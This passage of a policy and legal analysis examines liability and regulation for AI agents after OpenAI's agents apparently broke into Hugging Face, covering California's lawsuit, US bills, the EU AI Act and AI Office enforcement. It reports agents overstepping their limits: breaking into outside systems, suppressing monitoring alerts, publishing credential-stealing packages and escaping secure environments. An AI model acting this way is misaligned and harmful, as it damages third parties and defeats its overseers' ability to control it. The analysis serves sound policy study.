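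California's lawsuit of 16 November relies on public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither theory inherently requires proof that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face, and the state does not have to show a loss of its own.

A public nuisance interferes with something the public shares, such as a road or clean air. California must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable and affects a considerable number of people, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The state now argues that unsafe AI development endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

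That is a big step because lead paint was already on the walls of many homes, while most Californians have suffered nothing from OpenAI's tests. The state has to persuade a judge that future escapes threaten enough people to count as a nuisance now. Its allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times matters because a court would have little to stop if there had been only one accident and OpenAI had since fixed the cause. OpenAI replies that most of the cases it has identified were of low severity and had little or no effect.

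The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, California needs to show that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to mislead people. The California Attorney General compares the company's promises of robust monitoring and secure sandboxes with what happened in its tests. OpenAI's own reports supply much of the evidence, including an October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The deception claim looks like the safer of the state's claims because it concerns what OpenAI told the public and requires no theory about machines. OpenAI could still argue that its statements were accurate when it made them, or too general to mislead anyone.

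California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the risky conduct, but none of these remedies would pay for Hugging Face's new servers. The statute allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A judge could count a misleading statement as one violation or as one for each customer it reached, so a statement that reached a million customers could bring penalties of up to $2.5 billion.

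OpenAI has objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models, and that by 17 November the court had not ruled and OpenAI had not responded in court. But common practice does not settle what the law requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not provide radios, but a federal appeals court still held the owner of these tugs responsible.

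### Negligence or strict liability for developers?

The wholesaler whose database the agent entered would lose a negligence claim against a careful developer but might win under strict liability. American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend it to AI developers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the developer was at fault in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. This is difficult while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable safety practice. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

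Victims can sometimes prove fault without explaining how a model works. Anat Lior of Drexel University gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault without examining the software. An agent that logs in with a stolen password may be a similar case. Fault is harder to infer when an agent leaks a price during a negotiation, since a careful human negotiator might also let one slip.

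The best argument for strict liability is that it gives developers a reason to limit how much risky activity they undertake. In a negligence case, a court examines how carefully the developer ran a test and seldom considers whether it should have run so many. Suppose a test is worth $6,000 to the developer but causes outsiders an average of $10,000 in harm, even with reasonable care. Under negligence, the developer would run the test because it owes nothing for accidents that happen despite its care. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it would cancel the test or look for a safer method. It would also have a reason to develop precautions that courts don't yet know about, which is useful when nobody knows how to reliably train a model to stop attacking real systems.

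Defenders of negligence can reply that the tests in that example might also benefit the public, perhaps by revealing flaws in widely used software. If that benefit is worth $8,000 per test, society gains $4,000 from a test that strict liability would discourage. Strict liability can also make developers pay for other people's carelessness. PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic might each have been able to prevent the database's deletion, and a deployer that expects the developer to pay has less reason to protect its access tokens. Courts can correct for this by reducing a careless victim's damages, but that brings back the argument over fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

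Strict liability makes the most sense for dangerous tests inside AI companies, where outsiders cannot protect themselves and no deployer shares control. It makes less sense for an office agent whose owner can set a spending cap. Hugging Face might not need strict liability, because OpenAI's own estimate that a monitor it knew how to build would have caught the attack is a good start to a negligence case.

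### The White House and three bills

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on liability to keep AI safe. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws are better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa.

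This approach has much to recommend it because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies that know most about their models. But it works only if the creators are liable. The legal experts in the Bloomberg report doubt that they are, because the hacking law requires intent and it is unclear whether the developer or the deployer should pay. If the experts are right, an administration that prefers liability to regulation needs a new liability law.

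Members of Congress have proposed three. Unlike bills that would require licences or kill switches, these mainly determine who pays afterwards.

| Rule | Who pays | What the victim has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | Whoever was careless | A lack of reasonable care that caused the harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | The developer | A failure to put reasonable limits on the model's hacking abilities |
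| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | The developer, sometimes the deployer | A defective or unreasonably dangerous product, a missing warning or a broken express warranty |
| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | The developer | Harm for which the developer is responsible, even if it took reasonable care |

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would set a standard close to negligence and covers only hacking. It would help the wholesaler, who could point to the developer's failure to limit the model instead of having to find someone with a guilty mind, but it would not help the supplier whose quote was leaked. Representative Lori Trahan's draft is closer to strict liability. It is the only one of the three that would clearly make a careful developer liable, and so address the gap that Weil describes.

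The AI LEAD Act falls between them because it borrows from product liability. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. A deployer would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A company that bought its agent from a now-bankrupt start-up could therefore owe all the damages without having done anything wrong, and its only recourse would be a claim against the start-up. That is harsh, but the victim would have somebody to sue, and deployers would have a reason to buy from developers that can pay.

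The bill would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which might remove the $3,000 cap in the case of the chairs. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds a system for their own commercial use, so it might cover a research model that nobody sells. It is less clear that Hugging Face could sue under the bill. The senators' summary refers to harm to businesses, but the possible plaintiffs it lists are the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

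### The European Union's half-finished reform

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's national law therefore still governs claims that a company was careless with an agent.

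The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

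Under the directive, injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply a necessary security update.

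These rules are generous, but they would not cover any of the purchasing agent's three harms. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. The unwanted chairs are only a financial loss, and the supplier and the wholesaler cannot claim because they are businesses. If an agent destroyed a parent's family photographs, the parent would have a much better case than a company such as Hugging Face.

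The break-in has revived the argument over the abandoned directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, says that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law. They worry that people and businesses lack protection when large companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. Even if she is right about preventing harm, fines under the AI Act do not go to victims.

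### Personhood and insurance

Some lawyers have suggested making the agent a legal person, as a company is. It could then own money, carry insurance and pay its victims, even if nobody could tell which human was at fault. The idea is most attractive where there is no owner left to sue. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a possible network of agents that earn money, write software and create further agents after their creators have lost control of them.

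The main objection to making an agent itself liable is that it has only the money somebody gives it. A company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with $1,000 in its account, and a victim who won a judgment for $1 million would collect $1,000. The company would have less reason to be careful than it has now. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard researchers whose work Farrar reports, draw instead on medieval English animal law. They would hold owners responsible for their AI systems, much as the law did for dogs, and regulate dangerous systems more closely. They compare powerful agents that nobody controls to wolves, which medieval people tried to eliminate.

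Compulsory insurance deals more directly with companies that cannot pay. It guarantees the victim some money, and an insurer has reason to charge less to a company with spending caps and good monitoring. But many agents share the same few models, so one flaw can cause many claims at once. If 10,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $100,000, and the losses are independent, their insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If the losses instead come from a flaw in a shared model that affects every company one year in a hundred, the average is still $10 million a year, but the bad year costs the insurer $1 billion.

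An insurer that fears a year of very large claims will raise its prices, limit its cover or exclude AI agents. A government could promise to pay claims above a certain amount, as some do for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Insurance would then be easier to sell, but taxpayers would bear part of a loss that the developer was in a better position to prevent.

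## What does the EU AI Act require of AI agents?

The European Union's AI Act, unlike liability law, is meant to prevent harm before it happens. It applies to any company, including an American one, that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, and to systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before agents built on language models drew much attention, and the final text does not define the word "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent still meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. It is harder to determine which of the Act's duties apply to a particular agent.

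### Two tracks

The Act has one set of duties for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them.

The duties for AI systems depend mainly on use and are heaviest for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or if its intended use is in one of eight sensitive areas. These areas include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

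The duties for models depend on capability. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for large-scale dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models.

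Two agents with the same model and scaffolding can face different rules under the Act. A hiring agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and drafts rejection letters is subject to the high-risk rules because recruitment is one of the eight listed areas. An agent that buys stationery is not, because none of those areas covers its work. The firm that built the purchasing agent has little more to do under the Act than make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

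The difference makes sense because a biased ranking can keep applicants from getting a job without their ever learning why. But the classification doesn't depend on how much power an agent has. The purchasing agent can spend money and write to strangers, while the hiring agent might only be able to read files and produce a list.

An agent can also become high-risk when its use changes. If the purchasing company uses its agent to sort job applications, the company changes the system's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The firm that built the agent must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

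Agents sold for any office task are harder to classify. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other material suggests that the agent would be good at screening CVs. Narrower products may also be hard to classify. In an earlier study, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI.

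The duties take effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission's AI Office; rules on telling people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the eight sensitive areas, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

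The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring agent in the EU without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, although data protection and discrimination law already apply.

### From engineering to legal duty

From that date, the hiring agent's provider will have to run a risk management process for as long as the agent is in use. It will also have to meet requirements that closely match the technical measures engineers already use.

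Article 15 requires accuracy, which is easy to measure for software that reads number plates because somebody can check the plates. Accuracy is harder to measure for an agent that picks five of 200 job applicants to interview, because nobody can be as sure which five the employer should choose. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The relevant standard describes ways to measure accuracy but sets no minimum level, so the provider chooses a measure, decides what level is good enough and declares the result.

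The same article requires robustness, or resilience to errors and changing conditions. This requirement suits agents better because it does not assume there is one right answer. However, the Act's examples are mostly remedies for technical faults, such as backup systems, and agents can cause harm without a technical fault. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of pricing software at German petrol stations that learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense.

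Article 15 also covers cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues argue that it therefore requires least privilege for high-risk agents, and that written instructions to the model do not meet this requirement. A court could disagree, because they infer the requirement from the article's general wording, which does not mention permissions. However, the risk of prompt injection supports their reading.

High-risk systems must also keep logs automatically, and deployers must monitor the system in use. Article 14 then requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

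- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done;
- interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In most cases, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no authority has to approve the agent before it goes on sale. The provider decides whether the system is high-risk, checks it against the requirements, signs a declaration and enters the system in an EU database. A provider that follows the official technical standards is presumed to have complied. Companies play a large part in writing those standards. National authorities can later demand documents, inspect source code in some circumstances, and order a recall.

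Self-assessment is quick and spares regulators from examining thousands of harmless products. But it leaves the first and most important decision, whether the rules apply at all, to a provider with a financial interest in the answer.

### The Code of Practice

The duties for developers of the most capable models are already in force. The Act states them in a few lines, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, twenty-four developers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

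Signatories must look for systemic risks and always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer tests the model, works through scenarios, estimates the possible harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or hold back the model. The developer sends the AI Office its general safety framework and a report on each model.

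The testing requirements are the most useful part of the Act for agents. Developers must test a model with the tools and scaffolding that would make it an agent, not just ask it questions. A test might give the model a long task, such as handling customer requests, and change the conditions partway through to see whether it starts pursuing its goal by unacceptable means. Outside evaluators also take part. Gardhouse and colleagues are critical of much of the Act but call these requirements "comparatively comprehensive". The duties also fall on the companies with the most influence over the model, so the companies that buy it do not each have to discover the same flaw.

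The Code requires less of developers in how they act on the results. It lists possible safeguards for agents, including ways to identify them, protocols for communication between them, and tools for monitoring incidents. Developers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and justify their choice. The Code does not require an emergency stop or a particular method of oversight.

Leaving the choice of measures to developers is defensible, but it makes the Code harder to enforce. A fixed list from July 2025 would have been out of date within a year, and might have made developers spend money on measures that no longer worked. But if the Code required a particular monitor, the AI Office would only have to show that a developer did not have one. Instead, it has to show that the developer's selection was inadequate, and the developer usually knows more about the model. OpenAI's agents broke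 into Hugging Face long after the company had signed the Code.

### Where the rules fit agents badly

The Act leaves a gap between the provider's oversight duties and the deployer's. The provider of a hiring agent must either build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the employer that deploys it to implement, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the employer to implement them. The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. As Gardhouse and colleagues read them, these duties do not clearly require a demanding procedure, such as having a recruiter review every rejection.

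A national authority might read the duty to follow instructions more strictly. If the instructions say that a recruiter must review every rejection, an employer that skips the review is not following them. But the provider writes the instructions, and it has little commercial reason to demand much of customers who are buying the agent to save recruiters' time.

The stop button raises another problem, because Article 14 presupposes a safe state in which to stop. Suppose a recruiter halts the hiring agent after it has sent 300 of 400 rejections by mistake. The last 100 applicants are spared, but the other 300 have read their rejections, and some of the best may have accepted another job. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can follow an agent's behaviour closely enough in real time, or that halting and reversing it is always feasible.

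Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 in a way that partly avoids this problem. The article requires oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. On their reading, if an action is irreversible and reviewing it afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk, the oversight has to come earlier, for example through a confirmation before the e-mails go out. This reading is sensible and matches what engineers recommend, but it still relies on the provider's own assessment to identify the irreversible actions.

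Gardhouse and colleagues' broadest criticism is that the Act regulates models and products, while much of an agent's risk comes from how people use it. If the purchasing company raises its agent's spending cap from $1,000 to $100,000 a day, the possible loss grows a hundredfold, but no new duty applies because the model and its intended use have not changed. The Act also does not deal well with firms that supply an agent's tools, such as a browser or a payment connection. These firms are often neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act relies mainly on contracts to secure their cooperation.

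The duty to manage risks throughout a system's life is a partial answer. It requires the provider of a high-risk agent to consider what happens after the sale, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, and it does not apply to the purchasing agent.

### Agents that change after their assessment

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's requirements are so demanding that some high-risk agents cannot currently comply.

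Their argument starts from the rule on "substantial modification". A provider assesses its system once, before sale. If the system later changes in a way the provider did not foresee, and the change affects compliance or the system's intended purpose, it needs a new assessment. This works for a software update, which happens on a particular day. An agent may instead change gradually:

- It may choose among tools that the provider listed and tested in advance. This is expected behaviour and needs no new assessment.
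- It may go on learning, so that its underlying model changes with use. If the provider did not plan and test for this, it may well be a substantial modification.
- It may drift, for example by building up a memory that slowly alters its decisions or by finding combinations of tools that nobody anticipated.

Suppose the hiring agent keeps notes on which candidates managers liked. After six months, it ranks graduates of two universities higher than it used to. The notes could have changed how the agent judges people, or the change could be random, because language models vary from one run to the next. The provider cannot tell which without a record of what the notes contained each month. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider without such a record cannot show that its agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness and oversight, and so cannot legally sell it in the EU.

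The logic is sound, but it applies only to high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace. A provider could delete the agent's memory after each vacancy, or save regular copies of its memory, tools and rules and compare its behaviour with the original tests. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving such copies, although they warn that reliable methods for evaluating agents do not yet exist. They wrote in April 2026, before the high-risk requirements were postponed. The requirements they describe as binding will not apply to a hiring agent until December 2027, which gives providers a year to learn how to trace drift.

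### Starting from what the agent does

The same paper has practical advice for companies that do not know which rules apply. Instead of starting with the agent's design, they should list every action it takes outside itself, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the purchasing agent, the list might begin like this:

| What the agent does | EU law that may apply |
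|---|---|
| Writes to a supplier's sales staff | AI Act: people must know they are dealing with AI |
| Reads and stores messages that contain names | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and rules on confidential communications |
| Runs as installed software with a network connection | Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and reporting of vulnerabilities |
| Judges whether a self-employed supplier is creditworthy | AI Act: probably high-risk |
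| Ranks applicants for a job in the purchasing department | AI Act: high-risk |

Such an inventory also helps with safety, because it shows which permissions the agent needs, and it can reveal duties that the AI Act does not impose. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on how the GDPR applies to agents. It advises against letting an agent combine three activities without human oversight: processing untrusted material, using sensitive data and taking actions that affect people. A purchasing agent that reads strangers' e-mails, holds suppliers' bank details and makes payments may well do all three.

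The Cyber Resilience Act protects software against attackers, but it does not require an agent to avoid harming people in its normal operation. EU general product safety rules probably do not cover software sold by itself. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law requires precautions against such harm in advance for an ordinary agent outside the high-risk list. Of the three harms in the previous section (the unwanted chairs, the leaked quote and the break-in at the wholesaler), only the break-in resembles a risk that the AI Act addresses, through duties on the model's developer.

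### Was the Hugging Face break-in a "serious incident"?

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers an incident that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
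- serious harm to property or the environment.

Read literally, this probably does not include the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious violation of rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents copied code and data without damaging any.

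The definition is a poor fit because lawmakers wrote it for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. The Commission has tried to compensate with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code requires signatories to report a breach if their model's involvement led to it, even indirectly. The guidelines' examples include a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, so they evidently cover more than attacks by outsiders. On this reading, the break-in was a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch find the reading persuasive because the reports exist to tell regulators about systemic risks, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

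The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, which complicates OpenAI's position. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, went on sale on 9 July, a day after the agents began exchanging messages and two days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Since indirect involvement is enough, Sol probably brought the incident under the Act, and a useful report would then have to cover the research model too. If every agent had run on the research model, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it had no obligations to the AI Office over the incident.

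OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but it did not formally report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

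A reporting rule is difficult to defend if a company can reasonably be unsure whether it covers an attack by the company's own agents. Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to state that attacks by models must be reported, along with near misses that reveal a greater systemic risk. They would also extend reporting to models that companies use only internally, if the effects reach the EU, though they are unsure whether the current text allows it. The AI Office could encourage reports in doubtful cases by promising to treat companies as acting in good faith if they report everything.

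### Can the AI Office enforce the Act?

National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. The AI Office enforces the rules on models, and since August it has had considerable powers. It can demand information and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can require access to the model and its source code. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and none of these measures requires a victim to sue.

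The AI Office quickly began to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

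OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the investigation has no legal basis because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. The counter-argument is that the Act requires developers to test their models against attack, so it would be odd if it did not cover those tests. No court has ruled on this. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the testing that caused the worst incidents of 2026.

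The AI Office also needs people who can judge the answers it receives. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 125 staff in late 2025. More recently, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. METR, which concentrates on the risks from agents, has about 30 staff. The safety unit is somewhat larger, but it must deal with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as well as loss of control, and with every developer on the European market.

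Pay may be the greater difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical staff, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

No public body will match the companies' pay, which also includes shares. But the British institute is also public, and its lowest salary is higher than the AI Office's highest. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, whereas the Act does not say how the AI Office should obtain the computing power to test the largest models. Some engineers will accept less money for work they think important, but they may be less willing to wait for the Commission's slow recruitment, which also has to balance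 nationalities.

The Commission is hiring for the two units that enforce the Act. Together they had 71 people in August, and about 40 more posts should become available during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have about 111 people, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 in the safety unit alone.

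## How do the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Singapore divide the work?

The European Union has a binding statute and is still hiring people to enforce it. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and Singapore rely more on voluntary commitments, guidance and laws that predate AI agents. For each country, the questions are which technical measures the rules name, whether companies must adopt them, who checks, and what happens to a company that falls short.

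American rules and proposals mostly concern the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. British and Singaporean guidance is mainly for businesses that deploy agents. Chinese policy covers both groups.

### The United States: voluntary promises and federal pressure

No US federal statute in force specifies how developers must build, test or contain AI agents. A June 2026 executive order offers a voluntary 30-day period for the government to review powerful models before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. The National Security Agency and other agencies decide which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. Just Security, a law and policy journal, considers the tests worthwhile but objects that a voluntary system cannot bind developers who decline to take part.

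But staying out of the review may be risky. Also in June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this turned the review into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". A single case is weak evidence of such a system, but other developers will surely remember it when the government asks to see a model.

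A licensing system normally has published criteria, but as of October the administration had not released its framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the companies that helped draft the framework were largely relying on memory. It also reports that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

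In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. It centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the policy behind it as self-regulation. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

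An AI developer can hire its own safety auditor, just as a company hires the auditor who checks its accounts. But financial auditors work under statutes that set standards and punish misconduct. If a developer disliked its safety auditor's findings, no US federal statute would stop it from looking for a more agreeable auditor.

### The demand for incident reports

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Five days later, the group told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and to repair the harm. It warned that late reports and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". Stanciuc connects the demand to Anthropic's disclosure of the false police tip, while Gold (2026), in *Trump AI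 directive sparks questions*, connects it to the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted during testing.

A White House group cannot create a reporting duty with penalties by announcing one, even if the warning sounds like law. That normally takes a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises. The demand still puts companies on notice, and one of the people making it runs an agency that can investigate them.

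In November, the group urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website. This makes sense because a company that expects a fine for whatever it reports will be slow to look for incidents. But if reporting an incident removes the penalty for it, the company has less reason to prevent the next one. Agencies could avoid much of this problem by reducing penalties only for companies that report promptly and fix the cause.

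The FTC's own inquiries have a firmer legal basis. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company ignores such a demand, the FTC will probably ask a court to enforce it.

The FTC is applying a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which doesn't specify any technical measures. A deception case, like California's against OpenAI, depends on what the developer told the public, so a developer that promised nothing is harder to pursue. Even if the FTC wins, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

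### What four bills would make compulsory

Congress has been slow to replace these arrangements with law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Four proposals would do the most to regulate the companies behind the most capable agents.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would check | What the government could do |
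|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to stop a model and cut off its users; report incidents; preserve records | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown; fine up to $2m a day, or $20m a day for defying an order |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Undergo evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations, under a new Commerce Department regulator | Block dangerous models |
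| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before releasing a model | Independent organisations, under a new Commerce Department regulator | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meet government safety standards, including for internal use; report incidents | Government evaluators inside the companies | Halt or block models; impose civil penalties |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It is the most specific of the four about engineering. Developers would have to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut down the whole system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Officials could match the response to the danger,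 starting with a limit on the model's capabilities.

The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company at that revenue threshold that ignored the law for a year could be fined $730 million, more than it earned from the systems. The same fine would be about 1.5 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

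A kill switch would have done little for Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after they had left, so nobody would have known to use it. The bill's other requirements look more useful here. Developers would have to preserve model weights and activity records for investigators, and report certain incidents to Homeland Security. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* notes that Moran had already proposed a separate incident-reporting bill in June.

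It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the right model. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says Homeland Security could step in when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The break-in fits that description. But if the $500 million has to come from that particular model, a research model that nobody sells would be exempt.

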